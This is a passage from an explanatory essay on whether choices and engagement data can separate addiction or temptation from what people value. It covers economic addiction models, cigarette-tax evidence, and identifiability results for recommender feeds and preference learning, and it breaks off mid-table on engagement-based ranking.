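| Patient | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 | Plans to stop, and does |

A present-biased viewer and a steadily impatient one would have the same viewing log and differ only in what they planned the day before. *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) explains that only steady discounting, the formula banks use for interest, keeps preferences between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one from ever reversing as both come closer. Economists adopted this formula after Samuelson wrote it down in 1937, but experiments over several decades have found that people's preferences do reverse.

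Economists also distinguish people by whether they foresee the reversal. A naive viewer believes she will stop as planned, so she sees no reason to take precautions. A sophisticated viewer knows she will watch. The video is worth −2 to her the evening before, so she would immediately give up as much as 2 to have it blocked. Her willingness to do so is evidence that the viewing log lacks. The naive viewer would provide no such evidence, though she is just as likely to watch.

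It is unclear whether the present-biased viewer is akratic. If the 1 represents her judgment at that moment, she has changed her mind, and her case looks more like one of Holton's abandoned resolutions. If it represents only the strength of her desire, she may still think she should stop. The model predicts the same behaviour either way. It also doesn't determine whether the evening's −2 or the night's 1 is the right measure of her interests.

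### Rational addiction and the price of cigarettes

The theory of rational addiction, published by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy in 1988, assumes no such reversals. They defined an addictive good by two features. Reinforcement means that the more people have consumed, the more they want to consume now. Tolerance means that the more they have consumed, the worse off they are later for any given amount of consumption. A rational addict foresees both effects and still takes the drug if the pleasure outweighs the money, the later harm and the stronger habit. In this theory, an addict's choice therefore reveals a lifetime plan that the addict thinks is worth it, even if an outsider would find it dreadful. The theory includes habit formation but no self-control problem, and many economists now use "addiction" only where both are present.

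The theory can be tested because it predicts that people who expect cigarette prices to rise next year will smoke less this year, since a weaker habit makes it easier to cut down later. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy (1994) compared cigarette sales across US states from 1955 to 1985 and found that sales were lower when next year's price was higher. Economists took this result, and others like it, as strong support for rational addiction.

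Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found several faults in this test. Smokers could rarely have known next year's price, because states enacted only 8 of 160 tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance. Sales are also a bad measure of smoking when people hoard cigarettes. After California announced in November 1988 that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to around 6.

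Gruber and Köszegi designed a better test, using the months between a state's enactment of a tax increase and the date it took effect, when smokers knew the price would rise but it had not yet risen. To measure smoking itself, they used US birth certificates, which since 1989 had recorded how much the mother smoked, for about four million births a year. Mothers smoked less once a state had enacted an increase. The estimate implies that a coming price rise of 10% reduced their smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect. The result held when the economists allowed each state its own trend in smoking. New mothers are not typical smokers, and some may have under-reported, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that smokers never look ahead.

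Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction and found that smokers would still cut down before an announced tax rise if cigarettes are addictive enough. Like a rational addict, a present-biased smoker finds cigarettes less attractive today if she expects to smoke less later. Economists had treated cutting down early as evidence for Becker and Murphy's model, but both models predict it, so it does not show that smokers are rational addicts.

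The models predict different responses to price changes depending on how far ahead the changes are, so β is identifiable in principle, meaning that only one value would fit with enough data and if the rest of the model is right. Gruber and Köszegi could not carry out that test because their estimate of the response to announced taxes was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to split into separate responses for one month ahead, two months ahead and so on. They said that they had not proved time inconsistency.

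The difference matters a great deal for policy. If smokers are rational addicts, a tax should cover only the harm that they do to other people. One widely cited estimate put that harm at 33 cents a pack, leaving out second-hand smoke and low birth weight. If smokers are present-biased, a tax can also protect them from harm that they would have avoided by their own long-run standards. Gruber and Köszegi valued the life that a smoker loses at $30.45 per pack. When $\delta$ is 1, their extra tax for sophisticated smokers is

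$$
\tau = \frac{1-(1-d)(1+\lambda)}{1-(1-d)\,(1+(1-\beta)\lambda)}\,(1-\beta)\,H
$$

Here $H$ is the $30.45, $d$ is the share of the accumulated habit that fades each month, and $\lambda$ is the amount by which each unit of habit raises current smoking. With a mild present bias of $\beta$ = 0.9, $d$ = 0.6 and $\lambda$ = 0.7, the fraction is 0.32/0.572, or about 0.56. Since $1 - \beta$ is 0.1, the tax is 0.1 × $30.45 × 0.56, or about $1.70 a pack. The fraction is below one because sophisticated smokers already smoke a little less to restrain their later selves. If $\beta$ is 1, the extra tax is zero, however deadly the cigarettes are.

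Gruber and Köszegi thought that a dollar a pack was a safe lower bound for the cigarette tax, when the average US tax was 65 cents. Their figure depends on judging smokers' welfare by their long-run preferences, meaning the preferences a person has about her smoking from tomorrow onwards. They defended this by observing that a smoker voting today on a tax that began tomorrow would vote by those preferences. They also showed that a small tax would make each of the smoker's successive selves better off by that self's own standard, so the case for some tax does not depend on favouring the long-run self, although the size of the tax does.

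Evidence from outside the price data suggests that many smokers are not carrying out a plan. Among US high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking after five years, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. Adults also try to quit often, and 54% of serious attempts fail within a week. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledged that a rational addict might try quitting to find out how hard it is, but they thought it implausible that smokers would learn so slowly. A year later, in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), they judged the evidence at least as consistent with time-inconsistent smokers as with rational ones.

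### Temptation as a cost

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 in which people keep the same preferences over time but suffer from temptation. In their model, well-being depends on the options that a person turns down as well as on the one they take. Each option has a considered value, $u$, and a temptation value, $v$. The person picks the option with the highest sum of the two, and then pays a cost equal to the temptation value of the most tempting option available. For a set of options $A$, this gives

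$$
W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[\,u(x)+v(x)\,] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)
$$

In the late video example, the video has a considered value of 6 − 10 = −4, and we can assign going to bed a value of zero on both measures. If the video's temptation value is 3, watching scores −1 and bed scores 0, so the person goes to bed. But resisting the video lowers the evening's value by 3, to −3. If the temptation value is 6, watching scores 2, so the person watches, and the evening is worth 2 − 6 = −4. If the video weren't available, the evening would be worth 0 in both cases.

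In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an addict's choice reveals the sum of considered value and temptation, and that choice alone can't separate the two. An earlier choice about which options to have can. Someone who would rather not have the option of watching a video reveals that the video tempts them. Revealed preference still works in this model, but it has to be applied to choices between sets of options. The model also counts the effort of resisting temptation as a harm, which engagement figures don't show because someone who resists the video and goes to bed looks the same in the log as someone who wasn't interested.

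The model cannot explain someone who firmly intends to quit for good and then relapses, because its tempted person correctly foresees what they will do. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) raised this objection against several theories, including rational addiction. It reported that in 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% had stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% had managed more than three months.

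### Choices that cues trigger

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's theory treats much drug use as a mistake. A person decides in one of two modes. In the cold mode, they consider all the options and consequences, including the risk that using the drug today will make them more vulnerable later. In the hot mode, they take the drug whatever their preferences are. Cues such as a place, a smell or a friend trigger the hot mode, and past use makes this more likely. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) adds that addicts understand this susceptibility and try to manage it.

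On this theory, a choice an addict makes in the cold mode reveals a preference, while a choice made in the hot mode reveals only that a cue triggered it. To interpret a cigarette purchase, an economist would have to know which mode the smoker was in, and the purchase itself does not show that.

Changing the cues might help addicts. American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often after coming home than other young male addicts. Bernheim and Rangel suggest this is because the soldiers met fewer reminders of the drug at home. They also note that addicts are less likely to give in to a craving if someone reminds them of consequences they already know about. Such a reminder should make no difference to someone who has already considered everything.

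A change in behaviour when the cues change does not prove that the earlier behaviour was a mistake. Many people eat popcorn only at the cinema, and they may simply enjoy it more there. Calling the cued choice a mistake assumes that the choice made without the cue expresses what the person really wants. Other evidence supports that assumption for heroin users who spend years trying to stop, but it needs a separate argument for someone who watches cooking videos only when a notification arrives.

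The model implies that subsidising an addictive substance is good policy in some circumstances, even though people use too much of it, and that a ban may work better than a tax in those same circumstances. Someone in the hot mode buys at any price they can pay, so a tax on those purchases takes their money without preventing them from using the substance.

Bernheim and Rangel thought that no earlier economic theory could explain why addicts sometimes call a choice a mistake while they are making it. A present-biased smoker is doing what is best by the weights she has at that moment. They proposed that cues narrow an addict's attention to the drug and the high. That fits the person who forgets tomorrow's meeting, but it fits Sam less well, because he is clearly aware of his reasons for abstaining as he drinks.

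### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain addiction without relying on inattention. They distinguish wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Their theory, first published in 1993, is that repeated drug use can make the brain's dopamine system more reactive to drugs and to cues for them. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that they link to wanting but not to liking. In vulnerable people, the cues then trigger increasingly strong wanting, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. The change can last for years after the last dose, which would explain relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

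Much of the original evidence came from rats. Researchers can judge how much a rat likes a taste from its face, since rats lick their lips at sweetness and gape at bitterness. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any reward, but their faces still showed normal liking when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose produced no pleasure and no measurable effect on the heart or blood vessels. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An economist looking at the presses would infer a preference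 for cocaine, which the users would have denied. They may have felt something too faint to report, but their choices still revealed a pull that they did not experience as pleasure and did not know they were following.

In a study that followed alcohol abusers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Robinson and Berridge use this result to correct the common misreading that their theory requires addicts to stop enjoying the drug. They think there is little evidence that pleasure usually declines. Bernheim and Rangel, by contrast, treated a loss of pleasure with sustained use as one of the basic facts that a theory of addiction should explain.

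The strongest evidence that the mechanism can affect human desires comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease. Some of the drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop, binge-eat or use the internet compulsively. Robinson and Berridge believe that some people can develop similar sensitivity without any drug. They cite brain-imaging studies in which compulsive gamblers, among others, react unusually strongly to cues for their own habit. The people in these studies had severe problems, so the results don't show that most heavy users of an app are in the same condition. Some specialists also doubt that the theory covers opioids, though *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) argues that it does.

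On Robinson and Berridge's account, an addict's choice shows how strongly they want the drug, but not how much they enjoy it, and still less whether they endorse taking it. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* describes addiction as a condition in which people automatically rank drug-related things highest, whether or not they consciously endorse that ranking. People can also enjoy something without endorsing it. The woman who watches celebrity gossip, for example, may enjoy it and still think it mean. Asking a product's users how much they enjoyed something would therefore avoid mistaking wanting for enjoyment, but it would not show what they valued.

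### Addiction as choice

The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard reject the idea that addicts are compelled. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), Heyman argued that drug use remains voluntary, meaning that its consequences influence it. Much of his case rests on surveys in which most people who were once addicted had stopped, usually by about the age of thirty and often without treatment. Pickard emphasises that drugs serve purposes, such as relief from misery, and that someone with few other sources of relief may have an understandable reason to keep taking them.

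In Heyman's account, people nevertheless choose badly because they compare their options one day at a time. Suppose a day without drugs is worth 10 to someone who never uses them, and a first day of drug use is worth 12. After months of heavy use, a day with the drug is worth only 6, but a day without it is worth 4 because work and friendships have suffered. The drug is the better choice by 2 every day, so the person never chooses wrongly by the standard they apply to that day. But over a year, a life without the drug would have been far better, at 10 a day instead of 6.

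On this view, an addict's choice reveals a real preference among that day's options, which may be very poor, but not a preference for the life that those choices add up to. Pickard's emphasis leads to a similar caution. If a lonely man drinks every evening, his purchases may show that he wants relief from loneliness, and company might serve him better than more alcohol.

Robinson and Berridge agree that many people give up drugs by their thirties or forties, that only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and that addicts often resist temptation and respond to threats and rewards. They think most drug users are never compulsive. They propose the term "motivational compulsion" for the vulnerable minority, meaning a desire so strong that a person may resist it many times but is unlikely to resist it every time. Someone who resists a craving 99% of the time and faces it 200 times has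 about a 13% chance of never giving in, if each occasion is independent.

The dispute is therefore partly about words. Both sides expect addicts to respond when prices rise, so mothers' response to cigarette taxes doesn't decide between them. They do disagree about whether strong cravings or poor alternatives explain more, and studies could test that by improving people's alternatives while leaving the cues in place.

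Settling that dispute would not establish whether addicts endorse what they do. Robinson and Berridge explain motivational compulsion by asking readers to imagine a starving person who dreams of food and finds it nearly irresistible. This desire to eat is about as compelling as a desire can be, and almost anyone who was starving would fully endorse it.

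## Why the same data can come from compulsion or from value

A starving person and Frankfurt's unwilling addict both feel an almost irresistible desire, but only the starving person endorses theirs. So even if we knew exactly how strongly something attracted a person, we would not know whether they valued it. Clicks and viewing time measure that attraction only roughly. One might still hope that a platform could distinguish compulsion from value if it collected enough of this data.

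This is a question of identifiability, as it was for β in the cigarette data, which means asking whether the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value. If a platform wants to know how long a user's visits last on average, it has a rough estimate after ten visits and a very good one after ten thousand. But if it wants to know two numbers and sees only their sum, more observations don't help. A sum of 6 could come from 5 and 1 or from 2 and 4, even if the platform sees it ten thousand times. The argument is that engagement data are like the sum, with compulsion and value as the two numbers.

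### A feed with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a simple model to show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, so anything that goes wrong comes from how it interprets their behaviour.

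The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The feed shows her one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- *Value* ($v$) is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- The *outside option* ($W$) is what she could have gained by doing something else in the time that an item takes.
- *Span* ($q$) is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but each still costs her $W$.
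- *Moreishness* ($p$) is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self. If it does, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

When an item doesn't grip a user, her reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if an average visit is worthwhile overall, counting the items she will watch after losing interest.

A visit therefore has a wanted part, which ends when she loses interest, and an unwanted part, which ends when an item fails to grip her. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The unwanted part averages $p/(1-p)$ items, and there may be no unwanted part at all, because the last item she wanted may not grip her. The average length of a visit, $E[T]$, is the sum of the two:

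$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

She gains $v - W$ from each wanted item and loses $W$ on each unwanted one, so the average utility of a visit is

$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is zero, longer visits mean happier users, as long as $v$ stays the same and is greater than $W$. But when some content is moreish, a longer visit can come from a larger $q$, which makes the user better off, or from a larger $p$, which makes her worse off.

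### Two users with identical sessions

Suppose Nora and Leo use the same app. For both of them, an item is worth 4 while they are interested, and the outside option is worth 1. Nora tends to stay interested, and items don't grip her very easily. Leo loses interest quickly, but most items grip him.

| | Nora | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Span, $q$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wanted items per visit | 5 | 2 |
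| Unwanted items per visit | 1 | 4 |
| Average length of a visit | 6 | 6 |
| Average utility when $W$ = 1 | (3 × 5) − 1 = 14 | (3 × 2) − 4 = 2 |
| Average utility when $W$ = 1.5 | (2.5 × 5) − 1.5 = 11 | (2.5 × 2) − 6 = −1 |

Nora gets seven times as much from an average visit as Leo does, but their visits are equally long. The whole distribution of lengths is the same too. A visit of $t$ items can contain one wanted item and $t-1$ unwanted ones, or two wanted items and $t-2$ unwanted ones, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of all these possibilities gives

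$$P(T=t) = (1-q)(1-p)\left(q^{t-1} + q^{t-2}p + \dots + q\,p^{t-2} + p^{t-1}\right)$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ does not change this formula. For both Nora and Leo, 10% of visits last one item, 13% last two, and about 14% last more than ten, so a platform could not tell them apart however many visits it recorded.

Suppose both have something better than usual to do one evening, so that $W$ rises to 1.5. Nora still opens the app, because a visit is worth 11 to her. Leo stays away, because he expects to lose 1. His absence is evidence that he values a visit less than Nora does, which the platform could not infer from his sessions.

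Participation is informative here because utility can also be written as $v/(1-q) - W \cdot E[T]$. A user visits only while $W$ is below a threshold, which is 3.33 for Nora and 1.33 for Leo. Utility equals the average visit length times the gap between the threshold and the current $W$, so it is 6 × 2.33 = 14 for Nora and 6 × 0.33 = 2 for Leo. An analyst who knew the threshold and the average visit length could therefore calculate a user's utility without knowing $p$, $q$ or $v$.

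This depends on three strong assumptions. The analyst must know how much the user's alternatives are worth, the reflective self must control every decision to visit, and the user must correctly predict what a visit will be like. If Leo opens the app out of habit whenever he picks up his phone, his visits are no better evidence than his sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues note that someone who comes across a platform's video embedded in another site has not decided to visit. They suggest that a platform that cannot measure users' alternatives track the number of visitors as well as the length of visits. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people come, the new content is probably more moreish.

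Forced breaks could also distinguish the two users. A break gives the reflective self a chance to decide, so Nora would usually come back after one and Leo would usually leave. But the platform must already know how breaks affect people, which Kleinberg and colleagues say it cannot infer from the data alone. The platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. If they answered accurately, Nora would say five items and Leo two.

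The exact match between Nora and Leo depends on interest ending by chance, with the same probability after every item. The paper also describes a version in which interest fades at a steady rate, so the user always stays for a certain number of items and then leaves as soon as one fails to grip her. If the platform knew which version was right, it could tell Leo from Nora by session lengths alone, working out how long the user wanted to stay from the shortest visits and $p$ from the spread of longer ones. If a user's appetite for videos varied from day to day, the shortest visits would be much less informative.

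### What happens when a platform maximises session length

Suppose the platform can't observe utility and tries to make visits as long as possible. It tests increasingly moreish content while keeping $q$ and $v$ the same. For Leo, with $q$ = 0.5, $v$ = 4 and $W$ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Moreishness, $p$ | Average length of a visit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
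| 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.857 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.857 | No visits | 0 |

Leo doesn't want any of the items the platform adds to the visit, so each one lowers his utility by 1. He keeps visiting until a visit is worth nothing to him. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. While utility is above zero, the user still visits, and slightly more moreish content would make the visit longer, so session length can't yet be at its maximum. Below zero, the user doesn't visit at all.

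The platform's numbers would improve with every change until Leo suddenly quit. A real platform has many users with different alternatives, so it would probably lose those with the best alternatives gradually, while the remaining users spent more time on it.

The result would be less bleak if moreish content were also better. Suppose that $v$ starts at 3 and rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in $p$, with $q$ and $W$ as before. The user's utility is 4 when $p$ is zero, rises to 5 when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to zero when $p$ reaches about 0.88. Some moreishness is good for this user, but a platform that maximised session length would still raise $p$ far past 0.5, until the user's utility fell to zero.

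In the model, there are only two reasons why the most engaging content might not be the best for the user. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second can happen even to a user with no impulsive self. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. Kleinberg and colleagues left later research to determine which description fits real platforms.

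### Behaviour without a model of the person

The number of visits separates Nora from Leo only because the model specifies how the two selves share control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without such a model. They divided a person into a reward function, which scores actions by how well they serve the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes biases and lapses as well as good reasoning. They assumed that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any platform knows.

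They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour. For whatever goals one likes, there is a planner that ignores them and produces exactly the behaviour observed. Take someone who smokes every morning:

| Goals | Planner |
|---|---|
| Wants to smoke | Always does what serves the goals best |
| Has no goals | Smokes whatever the goals are |
| Wants not to smoke | Always does what serves the goals worst |
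| Wants to be healthy more than to smoke | Reasons fairly well but gives in to cravings |

All four explanations fit, although most people would consider only the first and the last. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the first three are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write the explanation out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The first three are hardly any longer than that. The first, for example, needs only that description and an instruction to give a point for whatever the person does.

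The last explanation also has to specify which cravings the smoker gives in to, how often and in what circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that this makes it much longer. They showed that reversing both the goals and the planner gives the same behaviour and an explanation of about the same length. So we can't use simplicity to tell even whether the smoker wants to smoke or wants not to.

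The simplicity argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation was the shortest, but only by building that explanation into the language.

The result applies to more than clicks, because a person's behaviour includes what they would say in reply to any question. It also allows planners that nobody would take seriously. Yet people work out each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as a lapse, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. Brain research, such as Robinson and Berridge's work on dopamine, helps rule out some of the strange planners, but someone still has to decide whether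 a dopamine-driven urge is a lapse or one of the person's goals, because brain scans can't show this.

### Present bias and the timing of choices

Most researchers who study a bias have a theory of it and want to measure its strength. Present bias is the obvious example, and putting things off is an obvious sign of it. Heidhues and Strack (2021) asked in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* whether delay is enough to measure it.

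A person has a task with a deadline, such as paying a parking fine. The task is more of a nuisance on some days than on others, and each morning she learns how much of a nuisance it would be that day. She may delay because she is present-biased, or because she sensibly hopes for a more convenient day.

A small example shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose someone must do a task today or tomorrow.

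- A patient person faces a cost of 2, 4 or 9 each day, all equally likely. She expects tomorrow's cost to be 5, so she does the task today if it costs 2 or 4.
- A present-biased person with a β of 0.7 faces a cost of 2, 4 or 15. She expects a cost of 7 tomorrow but counts it as 4.9, so she also does the task today if it costs 2 or 4.

The present-biased person and the patient person both finish today two times out of three. If the present-biased person had the patient person's costs, she would finish today only one time in three. But an observer who sees only when people finish doesn't know their costs.

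Heidhues and Strack proved that this holds for a deadline of any length. If each day's costs and benefits are drawn independently from the same distribution, people never become less likely to finish as the deadline approaches, whatever their present bias. For any such pattern and any value of β, some distribution of costs and benefits fits perfectly, as long as the person foresees her own bias either fully or not at all. A pattern in which people became less likely to finish would therefore refute the theory, but no pattern consistent with the theory gives any information about β.

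In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a fine. One has no present bias, the other is present-biased with a β of 0.8, and their costs differ somewhat. On any given day, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point.

Economists often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the costs follow a particular distribution, such as the normal. Heidhues and Strack tested the effect of that assumption. They imagined someone with no present bias, so the correct β is 1, and an analyst who has perfect data on that person's behaviour and knows the correct mean and spread of the payoffs, but has to guess the shape of their distribution.

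| Shape that the analyst assumes | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63–0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56–0.57 |

The normal curve fitted the data almost perfectly, so an analyst would have had little reason to suspect that the estimate was wrong.

The analyst could separate present bias from the hope of a more convenient day if she also knew, every day, how much the person would pay for someone else to do the task. That hope shrinks quickly as the days run out, while the effect of present bias changes more slowly. In the same example, five days of such data were almost uninformative, but twenty days gave a precise estimate of β, provided that the analyst already knew how the person discounts the long run.

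More deadlines seem to help much less in identifying present bias. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, studied fines that rise in steps, like New York City parking tickets. In their examples, a person with a β of 0.8 behaved almost exactly like a person without present bias whose costs had about a quarter less spread. People also forget to pay, which is another explanation for delay.

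These results concern tasks that a person does once, unlike watching a feed. Going to bed is somewhat like such a task, because each new video postpones it. But a viewer's tiredness at midnight depends on how tired she was at eleven, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. This makes β even harder to identify, because if costs can change in any way from one moment to the next, it is easy to explain any behaviour with any β.

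### Assuming the form of the bias

One way to tell compulsion from value is to assume which biases people have and estimate everything else. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt at this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They wanted to avoid a system that learns to predict a person's daily smoking perfectly but doesn't learn that the person wants to quit.

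Researchers simulated people walking through a small town in search of lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in there instead. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. The researchers assumed that each person might discount later rewards in a way that makes nearby ones especially tempting, and might or might not foresee this. They also allowed for false beliefs and random errors. Their program then calculated the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, given the route.

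In one test, the program was given two trips that ended at a donut shop and one that ended at the café. It calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a program without any model of temptation concluded that the person preferred donuts. A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on how likely the researchers thought random errors were before they saw any trips. Beth's detour also has other possible explanations, such as that she might have been heading for a noodle shop on her route without knowing it was closed.

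The researchers showed some of the same routes to 120 people, who also judged that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. This agreement is reassuring, but Alice and Beth are imaginary, so there are no facts about their values to check the judgments against. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it suggests that the program's normative assumptions resemble ordinary people's. The method also fails if people's biases differ from the ones it assumes. For example, the program gives each restaurant a fixed value, so it can't represent a wish for variety, which was one of the explanations the human judges could choose.

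*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) compares what users choose with how they rate it afterwards. In its model, each film or programme has an enrichment value and a temptation value for a given user, and both influence choices and ratings. The model assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate something.

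Suppose that enrichment makes up 30% of the score that determines choices and 80% of the score that determines ratings, and temptation makes up the rest. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.8 for choice and 6.8 for rating. A reality show with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 scores 6.2 for choice and 3.2 for rating. A platform that sees people choose the show but rate the documentary higher can work out which is enriching and which is tempting.

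Choices and ratings can separate temptation from value only if we assume that temptation counts for less in ratings, when people reflect. If we swapped the names, so that "temptation" meant whatever counts for more in ratings, every choice and rating would stay the same. The data show that two things influence people, but we need the assumption to tell which one they really want. The assumption is reasonable for films, but it fails for a person who rates a documentary highly to seem cultured.

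### Setting some choices aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposed judging welfare by people's choices, without trying to find out what lies behind them. Roughly, one option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the other when both are available. If choices conflict, the method does not rank the two options, a limit that Bernheim and Rangel accept.

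The conflicts they had in mind come from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of a situation that can affect a choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the order of the options or the time of the decision. They test a feature by asking whether it would still mean the same thing if someone else made the choice. The colour of a car would, so it is part of the option. Choosing a day ahead rather than on the spot would not, so the timing is an ancillary condition.

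The present-biased viewer of late videos chooses bed a day ahead and the video in the moment. She does not unambiguously choose either over the other, so the method cannot determine which is better for her. But if she would choose either bed or the video over a shopping channel whenever she is asked, the method can still rank the shopping channel as worse for her than both.

To get more definite answers, an analyst can discard some choices as unreliable. Discarding the late-night choices implies that bed is better for the viewer, while discarding the choices she made a day ahead implies that the video is better. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice because distance protects it from temptation, and others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. They write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve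 that controversy."

An analyst therefore has to assume which features are ancillary and, to reach a definite verdict, which conditions are suspect. Evidence about the brain could support discarding choices that a cue triggered, but whether it is legitimate to overrule people this way is partly a moral question. Yet Bernheim and Rangel concede that if analysts counted the choices people would make under every conceivable condition, so many would conflict that choice might be almost useless as a guide.

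Engagement data is more likely to have the opposite problem of showing no conflict between choices. A platform may record only what someone does late at night, with the next video already playing. In that record, the late video is unambiguously chosen over bed. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug every time, so by this standard the drug is better for him, unless the analyst already has a reason to discard those choices.

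### Users who know that the system is learning

So far, the user has given evidence through her behaviour without meaning to. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers users who know a system is learning from them and try to teach it. Each user has a reflective self that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive self that decides for how long. The system recommends whatever it expects users to engage with longest.

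One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she let the songs play, she would enjoy them, and the system would learn to play more of them. To get calm music, she has to reject the songs often enough that recommending them yields less listening time on average than recommending calm music. Suppose she would listen for 10 minutes when she accepts the songs and 4 minutes when she accepts the calm music. If she always accepts the calm music, she must accept the songs less than 40% of the time, since 40% of 10 minutes is 4 minutes.

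A user who turns down songs she would enjoy gives up that enjoyment now and benefits later. Shirali proves that users who look ahead past a critical horizon can steer the system, while the system steers the rest toward its own objective. The result also depends on other users, because the system has to infer which kind of user it is dealing with. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show strong disinterest, can shorten the horizon considerably.

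In Shirali's model, an engagement includes whatever plays automatically after the user accepts an item. The model assumes that the reflective self decides whether to begin each engagement, and that the system correctly infers users' strategies. Someone who presses play out of habit would violate the first assumption. In the model, the listener refuses songs that she likes, so a researcher who took her refusals as revealed preferences would underestimate how much she likes the singer. Only someone who knows that she is choosing strategically could tell from her refusals what she wants from the system that afternoon.

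All of these models assume that the user's values stay fixed while the system learns about them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject this assumption. They review psychological research suggesting that people often form preferences while choosing, answering questions and using technology. If so, an estimate of $v$ from January may be wrong by June, partly because of what the feed showed in between. A platform could estimate again in June, but if Leo had become fonder of gossip videos by then, the new estimate would not show whether he had discovered something he values or acquired a habit. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should judge the change itself, partly by whether the person endorses it on reflection. Designers would still need a way to observe that endorsement.

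## Feeds that rank by predicted engagement

The platform in Kleinberg's model aimed to make its users happy, and its only mistake was misinterpreting their behaviour. Most social media feeds also rely on users' behaviour, ordering posts by what each user will probably do on seeing them. Researchers call this engagement-based ranking.

### From predicted actions to a ranked feed

After a platform selects a few hundred candidate posts for a user, the weights in its scoring formula strongly affect their order. The table scores two invented posts with the simplified formula that Brown discusses, in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. It assumes that the user would spend equal time on both posts and that neither incurs a penalty.

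| | Friend's holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|
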